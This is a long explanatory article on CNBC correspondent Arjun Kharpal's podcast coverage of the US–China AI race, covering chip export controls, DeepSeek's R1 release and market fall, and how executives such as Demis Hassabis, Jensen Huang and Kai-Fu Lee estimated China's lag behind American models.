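# Arjun Kharpal on the US–China AI race and who is ahead

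## Arjun Kharpal's work and the question of who leads in AI

Arjun Kharpal is the senior technology correspondent of CNBC, the American business news channel. He works from London, and for three years from late 2018 he reported from Guangzhou, in southern China, where he opened the channel's bureau. His podcast has returned several times to the question of whether the United States or China leads in artificial intelligence. People who ask that question usually describe US and Chinese AI development as a race with a leader and a follower. This familiar description leaves much open, starting with what the two countries are racing towards.

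### From London to Guangzhou and back

Kharpal studied English literature at York and newspaper journalism at City University, London, and wrote for *The Times*, *The Telegraph*, *The Guardian* and *The Mirror*, according to the Boao Forum for Asia's speaker biography, *Arjun KHARPAL* (2019). He joined CNBC as an intern in July 2013. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, he told the magazine *That's* that he had at first covered the big American companies and the growth of technology in Europe, but had taken a keen interest in China and thought the international media covered Chinese technology companies less than American ones.

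On 27 November 2018 Kharpal's employer, CNBC, announced a bureau in Guangzhou, headed by him and "focused on telling the China tech story" (CNBC, 2018). It made the announcement at East Tech West, its own conference in the city's Nansha district. Asia Times reported in 2019 that the Nansha government had worked with CNBC on the event, so the channel had a local authority as a partner in the region it had sent Kharpal to cover. No source connects the arrangement with any editorial decision.

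His interviews from this period include Daniel Zhang, then chief executive of Alibaba, and Huawei founder Ren Zhengfei, whom he met in April 2019 to discuss the trade and technology disputes between China and the United States. In those years Kharpal told *Asia Times* that Chinese technology companies can grow very quickly because they have a market of more than a billion consumers. About two and a half years before ChatGPT, he was already treating AI as part of a story about two countries. He spoke to *That's* about "the increasing politicization of technology" and said the United States had recognised how fast China was rising, which had led to "some soul searching in America" about its strategies for 5G and AI.

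Arjun Kharpal is back in London, writing for CNBC's website and appearing on programmes such as "Squawk Box Europe", according to SXSW London's 2026 biography, *Arjun Kharpal*. He also presents "Built for Billions", a series on how the biggest technology companies grow and make money.

Of Kharpal's work, his podcast matters most to the question of who leads in AI. It started in 2018 and for years was called "Beyond the Valley". CNBC's *Beyond The Valley* described it as a show about technology outside Silicon Valley. Tom Chitty, a CNBC colleague, joined Kharpal on many episodes in 2023 and 2024. In January 2026 the same feed became "The Tech Download", with Steve Kovach in New York as co-host, and CNBC devoted the whole first season to Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Some listings have since dropped Kovach's name, and RAISE Summit's *Arjun Kharpal* describes Kharpal simply as the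 host.

### What the record covers

By about mid-2026, CNBC's *The Tech Download* had 115 episodes, or roughly 60 hours of audio. The fullest public list, in a radio directory, has about 80 of them and goes back only to 2022. At least a dozen of the listed episodes are about bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, and others cover flying cars, competitive video gaming and the right age for a child's first smartphone. Only a handful are about AI in China. Kharpal is a general technology reporter who sometimes asks who is ahead in AI, so the China episodes alone give a lopsided picture of his work.

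This account draws on those titles and descriptions, biographies published by event organisers, interviews he gave to other outlets, and other outlets' reports of what his guests told him. It was written without reading his CNBC articles, watching his video segments or listening to the podcast.

The episode descriptions and the quotes in other outlets support only limited conclusions. A description gives the topic, the guest and often the question CNBC presented to listeners, but not how Kharpal worded his questions, whether he pressed a guest who dodged one, or what he thought of the answer. Someone else at CNBC may have written it. Other outlets quote the lines from his guests that made news, so a long and careful answer about China may not appear in any of them. The list of episodes starts after his three years in Guangzhou, so it is missing those from the time when he was closest to Chinese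 companies. The list therefore can't establish that he never raised a particular point. It is better evidence of which questions the podcast chose, at least from 2022 on.

### Why a business channel asks who is ahead

In these sources, neither Kharpal nor CNBC explains why the channel cares who leads in AI. The most likely reason is that its audience could gain or lose money depending on who does. This is an inference, but CNBC's advertising supports it. In its blurb for *The Tech Download*, CNBC offers to explain what technology stories mean "for your portfolio, your business and the global economy".

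Chip sales are the most direct link, because Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from China depends partly on how US officials judge the gap between American and Chinese models. The two companies design the processors that most AI developers want, and the US government decides how many of them Chinese customers may buy. If Chinese models were far behind, officials could argue that the restrictions work and keep them. Some people would call the restrictions useless if Chinese models had nearly caught up, while others would call them too weak.

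The second link is spending. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have put enormous sums into AI, and a Chinese competitor that sells something nearly as good for much less would make those sums harder to justify. Bronwen Maddox and her guests made much the same connection in *Is the AI boom about to bust?* (2026), a podcast episode from the London think tank Chatham House. They discussed the risk that an AI crash could drag down economies that have overinvested, and whether the American or the Chinese approach will dominate in the longer term.

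Share prices follow from both. After the United States tightened its chip rules in October 2022, the stocks of leading Chinese chipmakers fell sharply (The China Project, *New U.S. chip rules*, 2022). Investors can't wait years to see how things turn out, and when one of Kharpal's guests estimated in January 2026 how far Chinese models trail, the markets site investingLive (2026) published a summary almost at once that also covered export controls.

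### China's plan and America's chip rules

Much of the talk of a race goes back to the "New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan", which China's cabinet, the State Council, issued on 20 July 2017. The plan set the goal of making China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) translated and analysed it within two weeks in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, and their reading is more measured than the headline goal might suggest. Rogier Creemers compared the plan to a list for Santa, with many wishes and little about how to fulfil them apart from spending money. He also thought it wrong to see the plan merely as a bid for world domination, since its drafters were concerned with domestic problems such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country, city transport and unaccountable officials.

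The drafters also admitted that China had not yet produced major original results in AI and that it lagged in high-performance chips for machine learning. Elsa Kania, who wrote the last part of the brief, nonetheless thought that China might overtake the United States and lead the field.

Five years later, the United States targeted the weakness that the plan had named. On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration announced sweeping export controls on sales to China. According to Fortune (2022), American companies could no longer sell China advanced chips for AI and high-performance computing, or the machines for making newer chips. The chip ban also applied to foreign companies if they had used American technology, software or equipment to develop the chips.

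The October rules on chipmaking machines addressed an objection to earlier restrictions. Washington had restricted some AI chips that September, and critics argued that this would help China in the long run because Chinese chip designers would gain the customers American firms had to turn away. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank, accepted that reasoning but disagreed that China would benefit. The September restrictions made little sense on their own, but under the October rules a Chinese designer might win the customers and still struggle to get the chips made.

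The Trump administration halted AI chip exports to China in April 2025 and three months later told Nvidia that it could resume shipping the H20, a processor designed to comply with the American limits, according to Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. From December 2025 to May 2026 the Commerce Department approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, but the records list the chips as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce for industry and security, told Congress that China had so far received only "minimal exports" of the H200, one of Nvidia's most powerful chips, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). At least up to that summer, then, the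 number of approvals greatly overstated how many of these chips had reached China.

### What "ahead" can mean

Paul Triolo and Graham Webster had doubts about the word "leadership" from the start. In their part of the brief by Creemers and colleagues, they noted that many AI applications depend on data from one language, culture or place. A Chinese company might build the best language software in the world for Chinese speakers and still be unable to sell it to speakers of other languages. Different applications also need different inputs, so they expected problems with the idea of one nation leading in AI generally. Their argument is somewhat weaker now, since today's large models work in many languages and at many tasks. But "ahead" still has at least four meanings, and a reporter who asks who is ahead has to pick one, knowingly or not. That choice is part of the framing, which includes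 the question a reporter asks and the comparison they treat as important.

When people ask who leads in AI, most mean which country has the strongest frontier model. Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given date. There are two ways to measure the lead, and people often confuse them. The time lag is how long a Chinese model takes to reach a level of performance after a US model has reached it. The score gap is the difference between the best US and best Chinese results on one test at one date.

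The gap in scores can shrink sharply while the time lag stays the same. Suppose, as an invented example, that the best American model scores 60 points on a test in January and 80 in July, when the best Chinese model reaches 60. The score gap in July is 20 points, and the time lag, measured at 60 points, is six months. American progress then slows, and by the next January the best American model scores only 85, while the best Chinese model has reached 80. The time lag is still six months, but the score gap is down to 5 points. A journalist could accurately report either that China had closed three quarters of the score gap or that it was still six months behind.

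If one country follows the other at a constant lag, the score gap equals whatever the leader gained during that lag. The gap therefore narrows when the leader slows down or when top scores approach the test's maximum, even if the follower is no quicker than before. The time lag also has a defect, because nobody can know it until the follower reaches the same score. In the July of the example, the lag at 80 points could still have turned out to be three months or two years. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was talking about a time lag when he told the podcast that Chinese models may be "only a matter of months behind" (Gülen, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months*).

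The leader in computing power is the country whose companies can use the most and best chips, both to train models and to run them for customers. The export controls target China's computing power directly and the quality of its models only indirectly. A laboratory with fewer chips can make up some of the difference with more efficient methods, so a country may be far behind in computing power but less so in models, at least for a while. A chip's location does not always show who uses it, because companies can rent chips in other companies' data centres. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under a US arms embargo and began to require licences for five more countries, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

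Another category is open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. A developer in Jakarta or Berlin can build on one without asking its maker or paying for each use. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek became known abroad for such models. A country could lead in open-weight models even if its best one trails the other country's best closed model, so it can be true both that China leads in "open" AI and that America has the best model.

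Finally, "ahead" can mean how many factories, offices and households use AI, whoever built it. China's government promotes such use through its "AI+" Action Plan, and Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* describes a World Economic Forum panel on the plan with speakers from Tencent and the AI company Moonshot. The US and China can also compete in other countries. Chatham House characterised the Chinese approach as spreading low-cost AI through the Global South. For that, a model has to be cheap and good enough, but it doesn't have to be the best in the world. Kharpal's 2019 remark about a billion consumers and fast-growing companies was about an advantage of this kind, which China would have whether or not a Chinese laboratory ever built the strongest model.

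## What his podcast asked about China before and after DeepSeek

Kharpal took up the question of who leads in AI soon after his podcast began. In its blurb for an episode from the winter of 2018–19, CNBC called AI the most important frontier in technology, wrote that the United States and China both wanted to dominate it, and promised to look at "where the race is headed", but didn't name a leader. The podcast didn't compare the two countries in AI again for more than five years.

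### Eleven episodes out of 115

The radio directory's list of episodes begins in 2022, but another directory goes back to 2018 and includes Kharpal's years in Guangzhou. It has descriptions of 114 of the 115 episodes, and the remaining one is about hydrogen planes. Eleven of the 115 are about Chinese AI or chips. Titles in quotation marks are CNBC's own, and the other entries give the subject.

| Date | Episode | Presenters CNBC names | Question or claim |
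|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2018–19 | AI in the United States and China | None | How do the two countries compare, and where is the race going? |
| 8 October 2019 | Surveillance with AI | None | China is perfecting the technology and other countries are trying it. |
| 27 April 2020 | Health technology | None | AI and other health technology could bring China's biggest technology companies new revenue. |
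| 14 September 2020 | China's chip industry | None | China needs strong chipmakers but will find it hard to catch the United States. |
| 2022 | Chip alliances | None | The United States, South Korea, Japan and others want to band together, partly against China. |
| Autumn 2023 | Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone | None | Why does it matter that the phone has 5G despite American restrictions? |
| Early 2024 | Chinese chips under sanctions | None | Chinese firms seem to be making progress anyway, with big obstacles left. |
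| 14 August 2024 | "Apple didn't mention China in its big AI launch. Why?" | Kharpal, Chitty | What stands in the way of Apple's AI in China? |
| 25 September 2024 | "U.S. firms like Nvidia get the attention. But what's China doing in AI?" | Chitty, Kharpal | Can Chinese technology firms compete with the United States? |
| 30 January 2025 | "DeepSeek: Has a Chinese company opened a new chapter for AI?" | None | Does leading in AI really take billions of dollars? |
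| 9 April 2025 | "Pony.ai CEO on the future of autonomous driving and AI" | Kharpal | What is next for driverless cars in China and elsewhere? |

The exact dates up to 2020 come from a listing in which CNBC dated each episode, and those from 2024 on come from a CNBC list of the latest fifty episodes. The approximate dates are inferred from the order of the episodes. For instance, the Huawei episode falls between one on the chip designer Arm's stock market debut and one on Microsoft's completed purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, both of which happened in autumn 2023.

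A stricter count would exclude the Apple episode, which is about an American company's troubles, and perhaps the one on chip alliances. Episodes on Huawei's phone software or ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, could be added. The share is small either way. About twenty episodes are about cryptocurrencies, nearly twice as many as the eleven on Chinese AI and chips, and only three of those eleven compare the US and China in AI itself.

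CNBC names Kharpal in three of the eleven episode descriptions, but not in the one about DeepSeek. He was a regular presenter at the time and may well have taken part in that episode, but no listing credits him with it.

### What CNBC took for granted before DeepSeek

In September 2020 the podcast's subject was chips. CNBC wrote that the "tech war" with the United States had made Beijing realise it needed a strong chip industry, but that catching the Americans would be "a stiff challenge". CNBC took the American lead for granted and left open only how hard it would be for China to catch up, and AI isn't mentioned in its description.

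The premise was still there in early 2024, when CNBC's description of the episode on sanctions recalled that people had seen China's chip industry as "generations behind" even before the restrictions. But Chinese firms now appeared to be making progress that the sanctions should have prevented. A few weeks later, on 23 April 2024, another episode explained that no single country can own the process of making chips because the supply chain runs through so many places. If that is right, the question of who is ahead in chips has no simple answer, since a country may lead in one step and depend on other countries for the next.

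The September 2024 episode moved the comparison to AI. Its title is partly a comment on the press, since it describes American firms as the ones that "get the attention" and leaves open whether they deserve all of it. Kharpal had made much the same complaint about the international media to *That's* four years earlier. In the description, CNBC went further and asked whether China's technology firms could compete with the United States. That question still puts the burden of proof on the Chinese side, and competing is a fairly low standard because a company can do it for years without leading.

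The question about AI was typical of the podcast, which often ranked places against each other. Within five weeks the podcast had also covered the United States, China and India in a "battle for supremacy" in space, and asked whether China could create a global competitor to Apple's and Google's phone software. Earlier that year CNBC had presented India as a challenger to China as Asia's technology powerhouse and asked whether London could "stay number one" in Europe.

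On 11 December 2024, the podcast released a year-end predictions episode in which Kharpal covered the US–China tech war. CNBC said he would give "his take" on what to expect in 2025, but the blurb doesn't include his forecast. This is the only episode in the catalogue billed as his own forecast on the rivalry. Seven weeks later, the podcast was discussing DeepSeek, a Chinese company that few of its listeners had probably heard of in December.

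### DeepSeek's release and the fall in the markets

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering, as OpenAI's o1 had done since the previous September. R1 is also open-weight, whereas o1 was available only through OpenAI. R1 matched or outperformed leading systems at a lower cost, and apparently needed less human input to train, according to Science Friday's *How DeepSeek’s AI Compares To Established Models* (2025). Reinforcement learning reduced the human work. DeepSeek had the model attempt mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and strengthened whatever had led to correct answers, so people had to write far fewer worked solutions for it to copy.

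The famous cost figure is for V3, the earlier model on which DeepSeek built R1. In its December 2024 technical report on V3, DeepSeek said the training took 2.788 million hours of processor time on Nvidia's H800 chips, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The company used 2,048 of these chips, few by the standards of the largest American laboratories. Nvidia had designed the H800 for China after the export controls of October 2022, with slower connections between chips than its best product had. Washington banned its sale to China a year later.

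DeepSeek wrote that the $5.6 million left out its earlier research and experiments. The figure also counts the chips at an assumed rental price rather than what they cost to buy. Comparing it with the billions American companies were spending was misleading, because most of that money went on data centres that would train many models and run them for customers. A fairer comparison would be with the cost of one American model's final training run, but American laboratories seldom publish that number. DeepSeek's training was probably still cheap, but nobody could work out from the report how much cheaper it was than American training.

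Investors reacted on Monday 27 January, a week after R1 came out and a month after the cost figure did. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent, cutting the company's value by nearly $600 billion, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company on the American market. In *DeepSeek shocks the world of A.I*, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN Europe put the combined losses in technology and energy stocks at more than a trillion dollars. Energy stocks fell because investors had expected AI data centres to buy a lot of electricity.

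According to Just Security's *Diving Deeper into DeepSeek*, people in the technology industry spoke of a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957, and President Trump spoke of a "wake-up call". Many others besides the CNBC podcast made episodes about DeepSeek. The law firm Paul, Weiss went through the models in *DeepSeek Rising*, policy analysts discussed Washington's reaction in CSIS's *DeepSeek Deep Dive*, and Carnegie Mellon University asked two of its professors what was new in the technology. The CNBC episode is therefore weak evidence that CNBC had any special interest in China.

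### The assumption in question

CNBC published The Tech Download's episode *DeepSeek* (2025) three days after the fall. In the episode's description, CNBC wrote that American companies had dominated AI, and that people had thought billions of dollars of investment were necessary "to continue to lead the AI race". It then added that "that theory is now being questioned". DeepSeek had cast doubt on the need for enormous spending to stay ahead. CNBC listed the threat to American dominance separately, as something still to discuss.

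The episode asked why American companies needed so much money, whereas in September 2024 the question had been whether Chinese companies could compete. The comparison was also now with one company, which CNBC was careful to call private, rather than with "China". Of the seven topics on the episode's list, the first two are about investors and spending on chips. Others cover the technology, open versus closed models, the prospects of Chinese chip firms and government guardrails around DeepSeek's chatbot. The phrase "AI race" returns to the description after an absence of about six years, but only as something the investment was supposed to win.

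DeepSeek's result is evidence against the idea that only companies with billions to spend can build a model close to the best. It is weaker evidence against the idea that taking the lead requires billions, because DeepSeek was following OpenAI, which had already shown that a model could be trained to reason at length. A follower who knows that something works can skip many of the failed attempts. American laboratories could also read DeepSeek's papers and use the same methods on many more chips, so cheaper training would make their chips more valuable to them. CNBC was right at the time to treat the effect on chip spending as an open question. The big American companies went on to spend more in 2025.

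The question in the episode's title, whether a Chinese company has "opened a new chapter for AI", is weak evidence of what the episode covered, because the same episode can be presented as an answer in one place and a question in another. In January 2026, one directory listed an episode about AI in schools as "How AI Will Reshape Education—What Actually Works", while CNBC listed what was evidently the same conversation in another as "Will AI Make or Break Education?" The shift between September 2024 and January 2025 is better supported because it also appears in the descriptions, but this is still a comparison of two short texts about two half-hour episodes. The questions also may not reflect Kharpal's own view, since a presenter can ask whether Chinese firms can compete while thinking that they obviously can.

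### After January 2025

The podcast published fifteen more episodes in 2025, and only one was about a Chinese AI company. In the 9 April episode, recorded on stage at a CNBC event in Singapore, Kharpal interviewed James Peng, chief executive of the driverless-car company Pony.ai. The interview was about a business and its market. According to CNBC, they discussed how the company was coping with "global challenges" and the future of driverless vehicles in China and beyond. Five of the fifteen episodes were about cryptocurrencies. The others covered subjects including job losses, a South Korean chip designer, the gaming company Razer and the fear of AI that people can't control.

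The way CNBC made the podcast that year explains a good part of this apparent loss of interest. Twelve of the fifteen episodes were recorded at conferences, with guests drawn from whoever was there: three at Davos, three at CNBC's own event in Singapore, three at a blockchain week in Paris and three at a Singapore technology fair. The Davos meeting ended before the markets fell, so the three episodes from it, released in February, could hardly have dealt with the crash. The podcast also ran fewer episodes overall, down from 40 in 2024 to 17 in 2025.

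There was plenty of news from China. In March 2026, the Asia Society Policy Institute (2026) described a surge of new models from Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Zhipu and DeepSeek itself, along with progress in Chinese chips and humanoid robots. None of these releases got its own episode. On the whole, the podcast returned to the race when a Chinese company surprised people in the West, and then dropped it. DeepSeek got an episode after it knocked hundreds of billions of dollars off American share prices, and the Huawei phone got one after it seemed to defeat American sanctions. The September 2024 episode is the exception, because CNBC did not tie it to a particular event. No episode was devoted to the export controls of October 2022, though they were the largest American measure of the period.

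The new season of January 2026 was about Google DeepMind, and none of its four descriptions mentions China. The one for the interview with Demis Hassabis lists his timetable for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do whatever a human mind can), his views on what current models lack, and AI for science. But in that interview he also said that Chinese models might be only months behind. So an episode can discuss the race even if its description doesn't mention it, and some of the 2025 episodes may do so too. For instance, in an episode that came out five weeks after the one on DeepSeek, Kharpal talked to the head of the South Korean chip company Rebellions about "big breakthroughs in artificial intelligence models", and DeepSeek may well have come up.

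## What executives said about the size of China's gap

In mid-January 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, told CNBC's podcast how far he thought Chinese AI models trailed American ones. At least half a dozen outlets repeated his answer. CNBC's episode listing, *Demis Hassabis*, lists Kharpal and Steve Kovach as the hosts, but it isn't clear which of them asked about China. Hassabis became DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist that August, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026).

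Other executives gave estimates in 2025 and early 2026, but to other interviewers. No second interview by Kharpal on the size of the gap appears in other outlets' reports. He may have done more, because outlets that reuse a CNBC interview often credit only the channel.

| Date | Speaker | Venue | Answer | Given to Kharpal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Paris, around the AI Action Summit | DeepSeek's work is good but contains no new science. | No |
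| 25 March 2025 | Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI | Reuters interview, Hong Kong | China is three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in some areas. | No |
| September 2025 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | BG2 podcast | China is "nanoseconds behind". | No |
| 5 November 2025 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | *Financial Times* AI summit | China is going to win. | No |
| 10 January 2026 | Lin Junyang, Alibaba | AGI-Next summit, Beijing | There is at best a 20 per cent chance that a Chinese company will lead in three to five years. | No |
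| Mid-January 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | CNBC's "The Tech Download" | China may be months behind but has shown no breakthrough beyond the frontier. | Yes, as co-host |
| 20 January 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Bloomberg interview, Davos | China is about six months behind. | No |

### Two claims in one answer

Hassabis first estimated that China may be "only a matter of months behind at this point," as quoted in Neowin's *Google AI chief warns China is only months behind Western models*. His examples were DeepSeek and more recent models from Alibaba and the start-ups Moonshot AI and Zhipu.

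He also said that Chinese laboratories had shown they could catch up and stay very close to the frontier, but he didn't think they had yet shown they could "innovate something new, like a new transformer". The transformer is the neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and most large language models still use it.

The two claims are independent. A laboratory might copy every advance within three months and never make one of its own, or it might invent something important while its best model trailed by a year for lack of chips. The lag can be checked against release dates and test scores, but whether China has produced a breakthrough depends on what counts as one. Requiring something as important as the transformer sets a very high bar. Most American AI companies have built on the transformer without inventing anything comparable, so by that standard China's record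 looks much like theirs.

There are Chinese candidates if the bar is lower. In *Is China about to win the AI race?*, Nolan (2025) pointed to a Tencent method that predicts continuous vectors instead of one word fragment at a time, and to a DeepSeek model that compresses text into images so an AI system can take in more of it. She added that Western laboratories might already have been using such methods without publicising them. If so, outsiders can't tell who was first.

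Hassabis was better placed than most to judge the gap because he knew what Google's unreleased models could do and how long they had taken to build, though he presumably saw Chinese models only when everyone else did. In the quoted passage he didn't say whether he was comparing them with Google's best internal model or the best one on sale. Using the internal model would give a longer lag. He also had commercial reasons to describe the gap as either small or large. A close Chinese rival helps Google justify its spending on AI, while a test based on the transformer favors Google because it invented the transformer.

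### Closing the gap or still behind

TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported the interview under the headline "China is closing the AI gap". The financial firm Motilal Oswal gave its summary nearly the opposite title, *China Lags Behind U.S. in AI, Google DeepMind CEO Claims* (2026).

Both headlines are defensible. A lag of months still puts China behind, and it would sound like rapid progress to readers who had expected a lag of years. investingLive made that comparison explicitly, contrasting his remark with a "long-held assumption" that China was far behind. But "a matter of months" is an estimate for a single date, so showing that the gap was "closing" would require an earlier estimate made in the same way.

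Some reports also took the lag as a forecast of when China would catch up. TechCentral.ie wrote that Hassabis had suggested the gap would close in a matter of months, and Neowin's subheading described China as "potentially reaching the frontier within just a few months". Nothing in the quoted passage supports this. If Chinese models always arrive six months after American ones, the gap will never close.

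The outlets also differed in what they left out. The Chinese business site TMTPost, in *DeepMind CEO Says China's AI Models Only Months Behind U.S* (2026), reported the lag and the strong test results of Chinese models but not the CEO's doubts about invention. Motilal Oswal fitted both the lag and the doubts into two sentences, so lack of space doesn't explain the omission.

### Did Hassabis change his mind?

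Hassabis had spoken about China eleven months earlier in Paris, two weeks after DeepSeek's R1 model set off the fall in technology shares. He called DeepSeek's model "the best work I've seen come out of China", but said it used known techniques, many of them from Google and DeepMind, according to TMTPost's *DeepMind CEO Praises DeepSeek but Calls Hype Overblown* (2025). He told Bloomberg Television that he saw no "new silver bullet technologies" in it.

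He also called DeepSeek's cost figure of under $6 million "exaggerated and a little bit misleading" because the company seemed to have counted only the final round of training, as Sun and Mackenzie (2025) reported in *Google AI chief says DeepSeek's cost claims are 'exaggerated'*. DeepSeek had acknowledged this in its own report. His claim that Google's Gemini was more efficient than DeepSeek's model is harder to accept, since he gave no numbers, saying "we just don't talk about it very much". He also had a commercial reason to play down a cheap rival. The week before, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had announced plans to invest $75 billion in 2025.

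Hassabis spoke to Bloomberg again at Davos on 20 January 2026, a few days after the CNBC episode came out. This time he gave a figure of six months, according to *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*, a PolitiFact fact-check (Tuquero, 2026). A summary on the website Stellar Moments quotes him more fully as saying "maybe only six months behind", and says he named ByteDance, TikTok's owner, as the most capable Chinese company. In the same summary, he calls the response to DeepSeek "a massive overreaction in the West" and again doubts that Chinese companies have innovated beyond the frontier. Tuquero confirms only the six-month figure, so the other remarks rest on one unofficial summary.

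His view of Chinese invention barely changed in those eleven months, and "overreaction" is close to what he had said in Paris about the hype. The reports from Paris give no estimate of the lag in months, so the later figure can't be compared with an earlier one, and six months is only a more exact version of "a matter of months". He credited more Chinese companies in 2026, which may mean that he had come to think more highly of Chinese AI, but in Paris he was answering questions about DeepSeek and so had less reason to mention other companies.

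Hassabis's views changed less than the news coverage of them. TMTPost's headline was about overblown hype in February 2025 and about China being only months behind in January 2026. On both occasions, Hassabis had expressed respect for Chinese engineering and doubts about Chinese science.

### Jensen Huang and Kai-Fu Lee

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, made the boldest claims. On BG2, a podcast hosted by the investors Brad Gerstner and Bill Gurley, he ridiculed the idea that China was two or three years behind. "They're nanoseconds behind us," he said, "and so we've got to go compete" (Windows Central, *They're nanoseconds behind us*). It isn't clear what he was comparing. Paul (2025), in *'Nanoseconds behind'*, took the remark to be about semiconductor technology, while Tuquero listed it among assessments of AI.

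In November Huang told the *Financial Times* that "China is going to win the AI race". He then posted on X that China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI" and that America had to win over developers worldwide, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says China is Going to Win AI Race*. Nolan described this as walking the comment back. The two statements aren't strictly contradictory, since China could be slightly behind and still be the likely winner, but Huang had gone from predicting that China would win to urging America to compete.

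Both versions helped Nvidia's case in Washington. Huang had repeatedly asked the government to relax its export controls (Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia's Huang warns China will 'win the AI race'*, 2025). In October he said the company's share of the Chinese market had gone from 95 per cent to zero (Ma, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*, 2025). If China was nearly level, it would be easier for Nvidia to argue that the controls were losing it those sales without holding China back.

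Huang could still be right despite his interest, but "nanoseconds" is an untestable figure of speech. In a more informative comparison quoted by Neowin, he put China well ahead on energy, the United States "way ahead on chips", and China "right there" on infrastructure and AI models. A chip supplier knows a good deal about energy and data centres because its customers need both. But if Paul was right about the September remark, Huang has described Chinese chips as both nanoseconds behind and far behind.

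Kai-Fu Lee once ran Google's business in China and now heads 01.AI, a Chinese start-up. He told the Reuters reporters Mo and Wu that he had previously put the gap at six to nine months, with China "behind in everything". He now thought China was "probably three months behind in some of the core technologies" and ahead in some specific areas, such as infrastructure software engineering. Lee's figures are easier to use than Hassabis's single estimate because they include an earlier one for comparison, and so describe a narrowing gap.

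Free Malaysia Today's headline, *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to 3 months, says 01.AI founder* (2025), left out Lee's qualification and applied the figure to AI as a whole. Lee is also a venture investor who benefits from confidence in Chinese AI. But five days before the Reuters interview appeared, Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout* (2025) reported his view that DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance would end up dominating the Chinese market. He didn't include his own company, so he was at least not promoting its models.

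People who don't run AI companies gave similar or longer estimates. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said in June 2025 that Chinese models were three to six months behind, but he was arguing against overly strict export controls at the time. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Tuquero that a Chinese company would match the best new American model in roughly six to 18 months. Sheehan doesn't sell chips or models, and he specified what he was timing. Epoch AI, a research institute, puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months, near the lower end of his range.

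### Lin Junyang's 20 per cent

Lin Junyang (Justin Lin), then technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, spoke at the AGI-Next summit days before the Hassabis episode came out. The moderator, Li Guangmi, asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin called this "a dangerous question" and talked about computing power until Li pressed him for a number. "I think it's 20%," he answered, adding that this was "already very optimistic", according to the translated transcript in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*.

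The press generally reported this as "less than 20 per cent". In *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, Liu quotes Lin as saying "below 20 percent", so the difference may come from the translation. Business Today (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported the odds of a Chinese company overtaking the leaders "through fundamental breakthroughs", a condition that wasn't in Li's question.

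Lin's 20 per cent and Hassabis's "matter of months" are compatible, although Lin's figure sounds worse for China. Hassabis was describing the size of the gap, while Lin was giving the odds that China would take the lead. Those odds can be low even if the gap is small. Someone who expected China to stay exactly six months behind would put them at zero.

Lin's pessimism carries some weight because it did nothing for his employer's reputation. But he had a reason to stress the shortage of chips, since Chinese laboratories want more of them, and Li closed the discussion with a call for more capital and computing power. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, was more pessimistic than Lin. He said the gap "might still be widening". Recent open-weight releases had led some people to think that China had overtaken the United States, he said, but most American models are closed and so don't appear in that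 comparison. Zhipu had recently listed its shares, so his frankness was unusual.

Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who had worked at OpenAI, disagreed. He thought the probability of a Chinese company becoming the leader was "actually quite high", reasoning that Chinese companies quickly reproduce whatever others discover and often improve on it, as they had with electric vehicles. The panel was split over the future, although The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* attributed the mood of the event to the whole industry.

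### Mindset or computing power

Hassabis blamed the lack of Chinese breakthroughs on "mindset" more than on technological constraints, according to TechCentral.ie. He thought that China had world-class engineers but that scientific invention was much harder than catching up.

Computing power is another possible explanation. Lin estimated that the United States might have ten to a hundred times as much of it as China. He said OpenAI and its American rivals could devote a huge amount to research on the next generation of models, whereas in China meeting delivery commitments used up most of the available computing power. Inventing something like the transformer takes many failed experiments, all of which use chips, so a laboratory with none to spare would produce few breakthroughs however bold its researchers were. Lin knew Alibaba's situation at first hand but could only judge the American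 laboratories from outside.

Yao partly supported Hassabis's view. He said people in China prefer safer problems. Once someone has proved that a method works, Chinese teams are confident they can master it within months, but few will work on long-term memory or continual learning, where nobody knows whether success is possible. He attributed part of the difference to time, since OpenAI began this kind of work in 2022 and Chinese laboratories started a year later. Lin also thought Americans were more willing to take risks, though he saw this changing among younger Chinese researchers.

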